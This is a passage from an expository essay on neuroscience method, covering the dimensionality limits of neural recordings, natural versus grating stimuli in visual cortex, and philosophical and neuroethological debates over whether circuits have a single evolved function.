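The factor of 0.8 can be derived in a special case. If the neurons are equally active throughout the task, the participation ratio equals 1 divided by the average squared correlation between the activity patterns at two randomly chosen points in the task. If the correlation between points a distance *s* apart also falls as the bell curve exp(−(*s*/λ)²), the average squared correlation over a range *L* much longer than λ is (λ/*L*)√(π/2). The participation ratio is then √(2/π) × *L*/λ, or about 0.8 *L*/λ.

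A grating's angle has a range of 180 degrees, because a half-turn brings the stripes back to where they began. If activity changes appreciably over 30 degrees, the NTC is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, and the averaged responses of 10,000 neurons cannot have more than about five dimensions. If the experimenter also varies the width of the stripes over five doublings, and activity changes appreciably over one and a half doublings, the second parameter multiplies the NTC by about 2.7 and raises the limit for the same neurons to 13.

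### Simple tasks and simple recordings

Gao and colleagues tested the limit on recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys as they reached from a central point towards one of eight targets arranged in a circle. Reaches lasted about 600 milliseconds. The task has two parameters, the time since the reach began and the direction of the reach, so the NTC is 4(*T*/τ)(1/Δ), where Δ is the angle over which activity changes appreciably.

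| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded units | 109 | 42 |
| Time for activity to change (τ) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Angle for activity to change (Δ) | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimension (*D*) | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Both monkeys' activity had far fewer dimensions than there were recorded units. Gao and colleagues conclude that the dimension was close to the NTC, so the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the responses explain most of the simplicity of the data. A dimension far below the NTC would have meant that something in the circuit itself was restricting the activity. If the dimension had been close to the number of units, there would have been reason to record from more of them. But if Gao and colleagues are right, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the macaque motor cortex would still give no more than about 10 dimensions.

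They could not make the task harder once the data had been recorded, but they could look at shorter stretches of a reach or at single moments across all directions. The dimension rose as these slices covered more of the task. It hardly changed when they discarded a third or two-thirds of monkey H's units, or half of monkey G's.

Whether the activity is close to the NTC is a matter of judgement. Monkey H's activity used about two-thirds of the available dimensions, but monkey G's used only a little over half, which leaves some room for the circuit to restrict it. The forecast for 500 million neurons assumes that the unrecorded neurons vary as smoothly as the recorded ones. The limit applies only to activity averaged over repeated trials, so it does not conflict with results such as those Manley, Demas and colleagues report in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population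 dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*. They found that dimension kept growing with the number of neurons they imaged across the mouse cortex, but they measured moment-to-moment activity, which averaging removes.

If simple tasks explain why the reaching data have so few dimensions, they may explain the same finding in many other experiments. Gao and colleagues gathered 20 earlier experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, and nearly all showed far fewer dimensions than recorded neurons. Pitkow and Angelaki (2017), in *How the Brain Might Work*, warn that the low-dimensional signals seen in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks. An animal could solve many standard laboratory tasks by taking a weighted sum of its sensory signals. If natural tasks were like that, they argue, it could wire its sensors directly to its muscles. Perich reports that activity in the motor cortex has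 more dimensions over a broad range of movements than during the reaches popular in the mid-2000s.

A low dimension measured in a narrow task is weak evidence that the system is simple. We have independent evidence for the owl, because the geometry of its head produces the timing cue regardless of what experimenters play through the earphones, and the owl turns towards natural sounds as well as artificial ones. We have no such evidence for monkey motor cortex, where the dimension was measured during reaching.

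The limit also applies to artificial networks. When the stimuli are a list of separate items, the NTC is the number of items. Averaging a language model's activations over each of 50 prompts gives 50 points, which span at most 50 dimensions even if the layer has 5,000 units. A low-dimensional structure found with a narrow set of texts may therefore reflect the texts more than the model.

### How few neurons are enough

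More encouragingly, the same theory implies that when a task is simple, the shape of a population's activity can be recovered from a small sample of its neurons. If the joint activity of three neurons traces a curve through three-dimensional space, leaving one neuron out is like looking at the curve's shadow on a wall. When the curve runs diagonally through the space, any of the three possible shadows resembles it. When it runs almost entirely along the second neuron's axis, a recording that misses that neuron shows hardly any of it.

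Gao and colleagues assume the favourable case, in which the activity is randomly oriented relative to the neurons' axes. Mathematicians already had results on how much a random projection distorts a smooth surface. By translating these, Gao and colleagues estimate the number of neurons needed as

*M* = (*K*/ε²)(*c*<sub>1</sub> log NTC + *c*<sub>2</sub> log *N* + *c*<sub>3</sub>),

where *N* is the number of neurons in the whole circuit and the *c*s are constants. The tolerated error, ε, is the largest fractional error in the distance between any two activity patterns. Because of the logarithm, a circuit with a thousand times as many neurons adds only a fixed amount to the bill. Halving the tolerated error quadruples it.

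In the reaching data, they treated the 109 and 42 recorded units as complete circuits, drew smaller random samples from them, and measured the distortion. For a fixed error, the required sample size grew in proportion to the logarithm of the reach's duration, and a straight line explained 83 to 98 per cent of the variance. The test supports the assumption of random orientation only for circuits of that size, and the motor cortex is millions of times larger.

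They also used the formula to plan an experiment that nobody had yet done, in which a monkey reaches to any point on a sphere around its shoulder. They estimated an NTC of about 25 and concluded that 300 neurons would keep the error to 20 per cent. Their estimate lets both of the sphere's angles run through a full circle, which covers every point twice, so the limit of 25 is higher than it needs to be.

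This may partly explain why experiments with a few parameters and a few electrodes have been so productive. But these experiments recover the shape of the population's activity without showing how the connections between cells produce it, so they do not yet provide bottom-up understanding. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the irony that when each neuron responds to a mixture of parameters, a small sample of neurons represents the whole population well, but it becomes doubtful whether anyone can say what a single neuron does.

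The assumption that unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones also fails in the owl's brainstem. Separate groups of cells there carry timing and loudness, so no sample from the timing group, however large, would reveal the loudness cue. Researchers can record every unit in a language model, so they gain little from this second consequence, but the first still applies to them.

### What larger stimulus sets reveal

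The theory predicts that the same neurons will show more dimensions when an experimenter presents richer stimuli. In 2019 Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues tested this in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, on a scale that earlier methods did not allow. Using a microscope that detects the calcium entering active cells, they recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice looking at 2,800 natural images. They showed each image twice and counted only the variance shared by both showings, which removed most of the noise.

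The variance declined smoothly well beyond the first few components, with the *n*th component's share proportional to 1/*n*. Natural images have a similar spectrum, so the decline might have come from the photographs. Stringer and colleagues tested this by whitening the images, which removes the correlations between pixels, and the decline persisted.

They also proved a limit on how slowly the variance can decline. Suppose the stimuli have *d* dimensions and the variance of the *n*th component falls as 1/*n*<sup>α</sup>. If the responses change smoothly with the stimulus, α must exceed 1 + 2/*d*. With a smaller exponent, the surface the responses trace out becomes a fractal, and an imperceptible change to the image could alter the response substantially. To test the limit, they showed the mice gratings that differed only in direction, and photographs reduced to combinations of four or eight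 fixed patterns.

| Stimuli | Dimension *d* | Lower limit for α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 1 | 3 | about 3.5 |
| Images reduced to four patterns | 4 | 1.5 | about 1.65 |
| Images reduced to eight patterns | 8 | 1.25 | about 1.5 |
| Natural images | very large | just above 1 | about 1.04 |

For natural images, the responses very nearly reach the limit. For the simpler stimulus sets, the measured exponents are 0.15 to 0.5 above it, but they follow the predicted order, rising as the stimuli lose dimensions. The abstract of a talk on this work at the École normale supérieure in Paris describes the responses as reaching the limit, though "close to the limit" would be fairer.

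The difference between the rows is large. If a power law with an exponent of 3.5 held exactly from the first component on, that component would contain 89 per cent of the variance. With an exponent of 1 and 2,800 components, the most that 2,800 images allow, the first would contain 12 per cent, and the first 510 or so would together contain 80 per cent. A laboratory that showed its mice only gratings would have concluded that their visual cortex is low-dimensional.

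In the second case, the dimension also depends heavily on how it is defined. The participation ratio of that spectrum is only about 44, because it gives little weight to a long tail of small components. Gao and colleagues say that for many spectra the ratio matches the number of components needed for about 80 per cent of the variance, but for a 1/*n* spectrum they differ more than tenfold.

Researchers are still debating how well the 1/*n* law holds. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) developed new estimators for recordings with more neurons than trials and applied them to the mouse visual cortex. They conclude that the later components fall off faster than 1/*n*, which leaves a larger share of the variance in the early ones. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports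 an exponent close to one in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons, and calls for larger recordings to confirm it. Neither result changes the contrast between gratings and photographs.

### What a grating leaves out

Gratings and bars of light have been the main tools for studying the primary visual cortex, or V1, since Hubel and Wiesel found cells there that prefer lines at a particular angle. From this work came a standard model of a V1 neuron. In simplified form,

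*r* = *f*( *k*·*s* / (σ + *n*) ).

Here *s* is the image, and *k* describes the receptive field as a set of weights, one for each pixel. The product *k*·*s* is the weighted sum of the pixels' brightness. The model divides this sum by a constant σ plus the activity *n* of neighbouring neurons, a step called normalization, and *f* converts the result into a firing rate, which cannot fall below zero.

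An experimenter has to estimate the weights from the neuron's responses, and a narrow stimulus set cannot determine all of them. The film of gratings described above spanned about 40 pixel dimensions. If its frames had 10,000 pixels, the responses would determine only about 40 combinations of the 10,000 weights. Two models that differed only in the remaining combinations would make the same predictions for every frame of the film, but could make different predictions for a photograph.

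Experiments can also miss normalization. A small grating on a blank screen does not stimulate the neurons that respond to the surrounding area, so *n* hardly changes. Knierim and Van Essen filled the surroundings with a texture of short lines and found that it reduced the responses of 122 V1 neurons by 34 per cent on average. For 41 per cent of the cells, the reduction also depended on the orientation of the surrounding lines. Vinje and Gallant showed monkeys films that imitated natural viewing. Each spike carried 1.85 times as much information about the image when the film extended to four times the diameter of the cell's receptive field as when it covered the receptive field alone.

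Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) propose in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that researchers may claim to know what the visual system does only once they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. By this standard, V1 was only partly understood. *Context Matters* reports that receptive-field models had been extremely successful with bars and gratings but were difficult to extend to natural scenes. The models of the time predicted roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in a typical V1 neuron's responses to films of natural scenes. Carandini and colleagues thought that models based on linear receptive fields could still succeed if they also accounted for the stimulus's context and history. They left open whether some other fundamental influence on the responses remained to be found.

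### The estimate of 85 per cent

That figure of 30 to 40 per cent is one of two factors in a well-known estimate of how little anyone understood about V1. The other comes from asking which neurons physiologists had recorded in the first place. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, lists three groups that electrodes tend to miss:

- neurons whose spikes are too small to detect, at 5 to 10 per cent;
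- neurons that do not respond to the stimuli on offer, also at 5 to 10 per cent;
- neurons that fire too rarely for anyone to notice them, at 50 to 60 per cent.

Simple arithmetic makes the last figure plausible, though it looks high. Suppose firing rates across the population follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spike per second, one of the distributions Olshausen considers. An experimenter who overlooks every neuron firing below 0.8 spikes per second misses 55 per cent of the population. The remaining neurons fire 1.8 times per second on average, so the sample is almost twice as active as the population.

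The three groups add up to between 60 and 80 per cent. Allowing for overlap, Olshausen gives what he calls a generous estimate that physiologists had adequately sampled 40 per cent of V1's neurons. In 2005 he and David Field multiplied this by the share of those neurons' variance that models could predict, which was 30 to 40 per cent. The result is 12 to 16 per cent, which leaves about 85 per cent unexplained.

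The product is a very rough estimate. It treats a neuron with a third of its variance predicted as one-third understood, and every unsampled neuron as not understood at all. Some of the unsampled neurons may behave much like the recorded ones, in which case the estimate is too low. If the three groups do not overlap, the sampled share is between 20 and 40 per cent, and at the bottom of that range the explained share falls to 6 to 8 per cent. The estimate also measures only prediction, not how well anyone understands the mechanism behind a successful prediction.

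Olshausen blames the choice of stimuli as well as the choice of neurons. He asks whether the standard division of V1 neurons into "simple" and "complex" cells is real or a by-product of probing them with bars of light. But he concedes that nobody can test every possible stimulus. A patch of only 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey has 2<sup>384</sup> possible versions, more than 10<sup>100</sup>. Every experimenter therefore has to choose a subset, and the dispute is over which subset to use.

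### Natural or artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon, whose defence of simple stimuli is part of the case for the first statement, agree that a good model must predict responses to natural scenes. Rust also co-wrote the review by Carandini and colleagues, as did Olshausen. The disagreement is about how to build such a model. Rust and Movshon would build models from responses to artificial stimuli and use photographs and films only to test them. A failed prediction then shows that a model is incomplete, but they think the photographs will not reveal what is missing, because too many properties of the images vary together.

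The opposing view is that a model built from responses to gratings misses whatever the gratings did not test. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* reports that individual V1 neurons respond to particular natural images in ways that cannot be inferred from their responses to gratings, and concludes that a limited set of simple stimuli is inadequate for identifying the key properties of these responses. The argument about unconstrained weights supports this conclusion, because no analysis can recover a weight that the stimuli never tested.

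For a long time, Rust and Movshon's position had a practical advantage, because fitting a model to natural images takes many presentations and physiologists could record from a neuron for only a few hours. Larger recordings and artificial neural networks have eased these limits. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues compared several models on the responses of 166 macaque V1 neurons to thousands of images. A model with a single linear receptive field predicted about 16 per cent of the variance not due to noise. A set of filters for angle and stripe width, like those that earlier work with gratings had suggested, predicted about 45 per cent, and the best network predicted a little over 50 per cent.

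Both sides can find support in these numbers. The network, which learned from natural images, did best. But it beat the filters by only a few percentage points, and the filters are based on what people learned largely from bars and gratings.

By 2025 the predictions were considerably better. Fengtong Du, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 29,000 neurons in mouse V1 over as many as 65,000 presentations of natural images. Their networks predicted over 70 per cent of the variance in the responses, allowing for noise, and needed only two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Also in 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a network trained on the activity of mouse visual cortex during natural films. It could also predict responses to kinds of stimuli absent from its training, including noise patterns and coherently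 moving dots. Models fitted to gratings had generalized poorly to natural scenes, so this success in the opposite direction supports using broad stimulus sets.

These results weaken the claim that natural stimuli are too complicated to build models from. They also make the 85 per cent figure less convincing, at least for mice, because one of its two factors has roughly doubled. The other factor may not have improved as much, because microscope recordings also favour some cells over others, and a score computed only on neurons with reliable responses leaves out the rest.

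Rust and Movshon's concern about interpretation remains, because a network that predicts a neuron's responses has its own weights, and somebody still has to work out what they compute. Du and colleagues tried to make this easier by fitting a separate small network, called a minimodel, to each neuron. They could shrink the second layer considerably without losing accuracy, and similar simplifications worked for monkey neurons. They then used the minimodels to study how a neuron comes to respond in the same way to different versions of a pattern, an experiment that would take far too long in an animal.

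## Evolved function: what it tells an experimenter and whether it is single

A model can predict how cells in the primary visual cortex respond to photographs without explaining what the animal uses those cells for. Mice and monkeys use vision to feed, escape, recognise companions and do much else. The barn owl's timing pathway seems simpler, because it appears only to locate sounds. The second statement of the pessimistic argument is that every celebrated circuit, like the owl's, had one evolved function. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a function.

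### Two senses of "function"

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Philosophers explain the difference in two main ways.

One account defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function. Wright later conceded that his definition counts too many things as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, so the definition would make letting the current through the function of his grip.

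Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this problem by tying functions to selection. In Neander's 1991 definition, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that made an organism's ancestors fitter and led natural selection to favour the genotype responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that an organ can then have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Selection favoured flight in the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors, yet a penguin's flippers are not for flying, so some versions of the definition count only recent selection. Others allow learning to confer functions as well, which raises the question of whether training could confer them on parts of an artificial network.

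Robert Cummins gave the other main explanation of function in 1975. For him, a part's function is its contribution to whichever capacity of a larger system an investigator wants to explain, regardless of the part's history. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain how blood circulates, but to make a noise if we want to explain how a doctor can detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope.

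Statement 2 requires the historical sense of "function", in which a part's functions are the effects that selection favoured, and how many there are is a matter of fact. On Cummins's account, a part has as many functions as there are capacities it helps explain, so it can have a single function only relative to a particular question.

Experimenters rarely have direct evidence about selection. When Payne watched owls strike mice in a dark room, he learned what hearing contributes to an owl's hunting now, which is a function in Cummins's sense. To infer the evolved function, one has to assume that owls which located mice more accurately left more offspring. Few people would doubt this of a bird that hunts in the dark, but the assumption is much less secure for a brain area that contributes to dozens of behaviours.

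### What an experimenter gains from knowing the function

Common moles eat earthworms, which was enough to suggest a stimulus for studying how they find food. In *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles*, Catania (2017) describes hiding a piece of earthworm in one of several wells around a chamber. He filmed the moles at high speed while a pressure gauge recorded their sniffs. They went almost straight to the food, even in infrared light, which ruled out vision.

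Because Catania knew what the moles were trying to do, he also knew what to count as an error. With its left nostril blocked, a mole veered to the right and usually looked first in the well to the right of the food. Blocking the right nostril had the opposite effect, and a control with an open tube showed that the loss of airflow was responsible. Catania concluded that moles close to their food compare the strength of the smell at the two nostrils. If he had not assumed that the mole wanted the food, he could have learned from the film only that it takes different paths when different nostrils are blocked.

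A known function can also supply an optimum to compare the animal with. The star-nosed mole, a relative that lives in wetlands, has 22 fleshy rays around its nostrils, and it needs on average only 230 milliseconds to detect a small prey animal, eat it and start searching again. Foraging theory explains why speed matters. Suppose a mole takes *s* seconds on average to find a large prey animal, which takes *h*<sub>1</sub> seconds to eat and provides *e*<sub>1</sub> units of energy. If small prey provide *e*<sub>2</sub> units and take *h*<sub>2</sub> seconds, the mole gains by stopping for them when

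*e*<sub>2</sub>/*h*<sub>2</sub> > *e*<sub>1</sub>/(*s* + *h*<sub>1</sub>).

In an invented example, a mole that takes 40 seconds to find a large worm and 10 seconds to eat it gains 100 units of energy, or 2 units per second. A small larva that provides 1 unit is then worth eating only if it takes less than half a second; otherwise the mole would do better to keep looking for worms. At 230 milliseconds, the larva yields 4.3 units per second. Catania argues that the star allows the mole to specialise in small prey for at least part of its diet, citing its unusual front teeth and earlier analyses of its gut contents.

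The star looks rather like an antenna, and in the 1980s some researchers initially thought it might detect electric fields, as the platypus's bill does. Catania helped test the idea as an undergraduate, and the moles seemed indifferent to electric fields. When he examined the star under a microscope, he found that it was covered with touch receptors and saw no sign of electroreceptors.

Recordings from the mole's cortex then showed that the eleventh ray on each side takes up more of the brain's map of the star than any other ray, although it is small and has few receptors. Films of foraging moles explained why. A mole touches things with its other rays and then jerks the star so that the eleventh pair can examine them, much as people turn their eyes to look directly at something. Knowing the function beforehand was not strictly necessary, since the anatomy and the recordings came first, but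 Catania could not make sense of the map until he knew how the mole used the ray.

### Choosing the specialist

August Krogh observed in 1929 that many problems are most convenient to study in one animal or a few. Neuroethologists usually take this as advice to choose specialized animals, as they did with the barn owl. Beetz gives an example from the search for place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Researchers failed to find them in quails. Others found them in the tufted titmouse, a bird that hides food and has to remember where, and had less success in the zebra finch, which doesn't hoard.

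The advice is sensible, but it makes the resulting successes a biased sample. Suppose there are 100 attempts to explain a circuit, 90 in specialists and 10 in other animals. If every attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, we should expect 10 successes, 9 of them in specialists. If the chance is 30 per cent in specialists and still 10 per cent in other animals, we should expect 28 successes, 27 of them in specialists. The specialists' share of the successes is 90 per cent in the first case and 96 per cent in the second, so a list of famous cases can hardly show whether specialists are easier to explain. Settling that would require counting the failures, which review articles rarely report. Catania writes that it is tempting to keep a running tally of his own failed ideas and experiments, and that it would make a depressing statistic.

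The bird studies are more informative because researchers looked for the same cells in species with different needs and reported where they had trouble. The results support the weakest reading of "made possible", that specialisation raises the chance of success. They do not support the strict reading, because most knowledge of place cells comes from rats, and Froemke counts rodents among the behavioural generalists.

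Researchers also choose animals for reasons other than specialisation. Beetz classified 2,636 abstracts from neuroethology congresses held between 2010 and 2022. About 37 per cent were on insects, and flies were the largest insect group, which he attributes to the genetic tools available for fruit flies. A specialist animal may also have large cells or a circuit that is easy to reach, so success in understanding the circuit could be due to the specialisation or to these practical advantages.

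### The frog's four kinds of fibre

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues chose the frog for *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) partly for convenience. Its eyes do not follow moving objects, its retina has no specialised central region, and the connections from eye to brain are relatively simple. Its habits also seemed simple. A frog leaps at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, but will starve surrounded by food that does not move. It escapes enemies mainly by seeing them, and it finds mates by sound and touch.

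Earlier physiologists had studied the frog's retina with small spots of light and found fibres that responded when a spot appeared, when it disappeared, or at both moments. Lettvin and colleagues objected that this choice of stimulus assumed the eye sends the brain a point-by-point copy of the light falling on it. They argued that the purpose of a frog's vision is to get food and evade predators, so they showed the animal things it might eat, things it might flee from, and geometrical shapes.

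They placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across in front of the eye and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects over the inner surface. Meanwhile they recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve and from the fibres' endings in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain. Nearly all the fibres belonged to one of four groups.

| Type of fibre | Width of receptive field | What makes it fire |
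|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | about 2° | a sharp edge, moving or still |
| Convexity detector | somewhat larger | a small dark object with a curved or cornered outline |
| Moving-edge detector | about 12° | any visible edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming detector | about 15° | a fall in brightness |

The convexity detectors impressed Lettvin and his colleagues most. When they moved a dark 8-degree square through a fibre's 7-degree-wide field, the fibre responded well if a corner led but not if an edge did. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

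Knowing the function helped Lettvin and colleagues choose stimuli, but they learned that the relevant variable was curvature only by trying many objects and noting what the effective ones had in common. They thought it hardly possible to measure the response to every pattern, because a moving pattern has too many independent variables. They therefore named each fibre after the quality that excited it most, so the names depend on which objects they tried.

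Even this simple eye does not fit the idea of a single function well. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog's vision serves two purposes. The optic nerve carries four kinds of signal, plus a few fibres that measure how dark it is, and none of the four clearly serves only one purpose. A contrast detector, for example, responds to the edge of an insect, a heron or a lily pad. The four groups of fibres end in four layers of the tectum, where their maps of the visual field line up, so a single tectal cell that reaches through all the layers could combine their signals.

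### The toad's worms and antiworms

Lettvin and colleagues recorded from frogs that were lying still. Testing whether a cell responds most to the same stimuli as the animal requires measuring both responses. Jörg-Peter Ewert and his co-workers measured both in common toads, using black stripes that moved across a white background. They called a stripe moving lengthwise a worm and one moving broadside on an antiworm.

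Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, began with a square of 2.5 millimetres. They stretched it to 2, 4, 8 and 10 times its length, either along its path or across it. As a stripe circled round the toad, they counted how many times a minute the toad turned towards it, and they repeated this with 20 animals. To compare the two orientations they used

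*D* = (*R*<sub>W</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / (*R*<sub>W</sub> + *R*<sub>A</sub>),

where *R*<sub>W</sub> is the response to the worm and *R*<sub>A</sub> the response to the antiworm of the same size. A toad that turned 30 times for the worm and 10 times for the antiworm would score 0.5, and one that ignored the antiworm completely would score 1.

They had recorded from 10 to 21 neurons of each of six classes, using stripes in the same proportions. They then calculated how closely each class's response curves followed the toads' behaviour, where 1 was a perfect match.

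| Class of neuron | Location | Match for antiworms | Match for worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | retina | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | retina | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | pretectal thalamus | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | optic tectum | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every cell class matched the behaviour about equally well for worms, so an experimenter who had only lengthened stripes along their path could not have told the classes apart. Only the antiworms distinguished the T5(2) cells from the others. The evidence is limited because each curve covers only five stripe lengths and the correlation compares the curves' shapes, not their heights. Ewert and colleagues concluded that the T5(2) cells were selective for worms, but they found no cell that responded to one configuration alone.

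Later recordings from freely moving toads are stronger evidence. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, reports that when a worm-like stripe appeared, a T5(2) cell's firing rose steeply just before the toad turned towards it. An antiworm produced one or two spikes, and the toad stayed still. Ewert explains the preference as a subtraction. The cell receives excitation from within the tectum and inhibition from the pretectal thalamus, a neighbouring area whose cells respond best to large objects and to stripes moving broadside on. In simplified form,

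*r* = max(0, *aE* − *bI*),

where *E* is the excitation, *I* the inhibition, and *a* and *b* their strengths. Destroying the pretectal area sets *b* to zero, so any moving object should excite the cell. In the experiment, the cell lost its preference for worms, and toads with such damage tried to catch anything that moved and no longer fled.

The toad therefore recognises prey partly with cells that also help it escape enemies. The same visual system has a third job in the mating season, when toads look mainly for mates and are much less ready to catch prey. Learning also changes the system. Toads fed by hand lose much of their selectivity for worms, but regain it if experimenters inactivate a forebrain region involved in learning. A stripe moving lengthwise could stand for a beetle, a woodlouse, a millipede or a worm, so Ewert prefers "prey detector" to "worm detector".

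Despite this, the group explained a good deal about how a toad catches prey. They could count one behaviour, the turn towards the stimulus, in toads that were ready to perform it. This suggests a weaker condition than the one in statement 2. A circuit may serve several functions as long as experimenters can study one of them while the others stay fixed or inactive.

Even that condition can be hard to meet in a much smaller nervous system. Anderson and Finlay cite work on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. When a well-fed worm avoids the smell of octanol, one class of sensory neuron produces almost all of the avoidance. After an hour without food, three classes contribute. The first class also helps worms gather in groups or keep apart, depending on a receptor in a neighbouring cell. An experimenter who tested only well-fed worms would have concluded that the neuron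 had a single function.

### Flies, food or small dark moving things

Philosophers have instead used the frog to test whether evolved functions can explain what a brain state is about. Suppose some of a frog's cells fire, and the frog snaps. The cells might signal that a fly is present, or food, or just something small, dark and moving. For the frog's ancestors, these nearly always came together. Selection favoured frogs whose cells fired at such things, and this history of selection seems to fit all three descriptions equally well.

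The choice of function affects what counts as an error. A frog will snap at an airgun pellet. Its cells have responded wrongly if their function is to detect food, but correctly if it is to detect small dark moving things. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to explaining mental content by biological function.

Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for rules out one candidate. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green, it selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Likewise, the frog gained nothing from an insect being a fly rather than a beetle. But being small, dark and moving caused the cells to fire, and being nutritious caused the frog to thrive, so these two candidates remain.

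According to Neander, a sensory cell represents the properties it has the function of responding to. She uses Ewert's toads as an example. A healthy toad that snaps at a moving piece of cardboard correctly represents it as having a worm-like shape and motion, while a toad with a damaged pretectal area that hunts an antiworm misrepresents it. Millikan looks instead at the parts of the frog that use the signal. The tongue and stomach can do their jobs only if food is there, so she argues that the signal means food and that a frog snapping at a pellet misrepresents it.

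Neither answer has settled the matter. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and finds that the most important objections still have no satisfactory reply.

As a physiologist, Ewert could measure the toad's preferences without choosing between the disputed descriptions, because they all allow the same predictions about how a cell will respond to a given stripe. But he had to choose what to count as a mistake. Toads snap at the leading end of a black stripe on a white background, but at the trailing end of a white stripe on black, where they usually miss. That is an error if the function is to catch prey. Ewert also offers a description on which the toad makes no error, because in both cases it aims at the end where the background darkens as the stripe moves.

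The same issue arises with the owl. When Payne's owls struck a wad of paper, they located a sound but failed to find a mouse. Knudsen and Konishi measured success as an angle, so they in effect chose to describe the function in terms of sound. Their experiments depended more on that choice than on the facts about selection.

### Does every trait have a purpose?

In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected more broadly that biologists divide an organism into traits and invent a purpose for each. When one story fails, they said, biologists tend to make up another, without considering that the trait may have arisen by chance, as a side effect of growth, or because its genes also affect something else. They illustrated the mistake with spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces left between the arches when a dome rests on four arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are a by-product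 of the arches, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

Brains offer some support for this. Anderson and Finlay report that the sizes of brain parts vary together so closely across species that differences in behaviour could explain only a few percent of the variation. The size of a brain part may therefore depend more on the size of the whole brain than on what that part does.

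Defenders of the method reply that trying another explanation when one fails is how science normally works. Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that physiology had advanced for centuries by asking what organs are for. John Maynard Smith had argued in 1978 that biologists can use optimality models without assuming that nature always finds the best solution. In his view, when an animal departs from a model, they learn that they were wrong about its constraints or about what it was maximising.

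The star-nosed mole partly fits Gould and Lewontin's complaint, because researchers replaced one purpose for the star with another when the electrical hypothesis failed. But they also measured the star's receptors and how fast the animal eats, and any of these measurements could have counted against the new purpose. The complaint applies better to purposes that nobody has tested.

The objection also applies to how finely one divides an animal. Ganglion cells are the retina's output cells, and their axons form the optic nerve. In 2016 Tom Baden, Thomas Euler and colleagues recorded the responses of more than 11,000 of them in the mouse and sorted them into at least 32 types, compared with four main groups in the frog. Some ganglion cells contain their own light-sensitive pigment and help to set the body clock and the width of the pupil, so "vision" is a poor description of a single function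 for all ganglion cells. Each type may have one function of its own, but anyone who keeps dividing a system will eventually reach parts that do one thing.

The owl's circuit seems to have a single function partly because researchers drew its boundary around the pathway that computes direction. Owls also use the same ears and auditory nerve to hear one another's calls. Statement 2 would then partly reflect where researchers chose to draw the boundary.

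### Animals that do many things

An experimenter studying a specialist can begin with what the animal is best at. Froemke doubts that this is possible for generalists. He asks whether sending a robot to Mars, or taking part in an online seminar, is natural behaviour for a human being. Schoolchildren regularly memorise lists of words, which psychologists often describe as an artificial task. He also suggests that the native habitat of common laboratory mouse strains is now the animal house. Generalists succeed because they can adapt to wherever they live, so no single environment defines what their brains are for.

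Froemke would rather judge behaviour by an objective outcome, such as whether the animal or its young survive, than call it natural because it is common in a given setting. Vision researchers measure which features are common in natural scenes, but he finds the same approach insufficient for behaviour because some rare events matter most. Giving birth, for example, takes up a tiny part of an animal's life but changes the rest of it.

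Experiments on prairie voles show what such an outcome can add. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, which a long line of work had linked to the hormone oxytocin. In 2023 researchers deleted the gene for the oxytocin receptor, and at first the voles seemed to prefer their partners as much as normal voles did. A later study by the same group found a deficit in partner preference after 6 hours of living together, though not after 5 days. But only about half of the pups born to mothers without the receptor survived, compared with nearly all the pups of normal mothers. An experimenter who assumed that the receptor's only function was pair bonding would have had no reason to measure pup survival.

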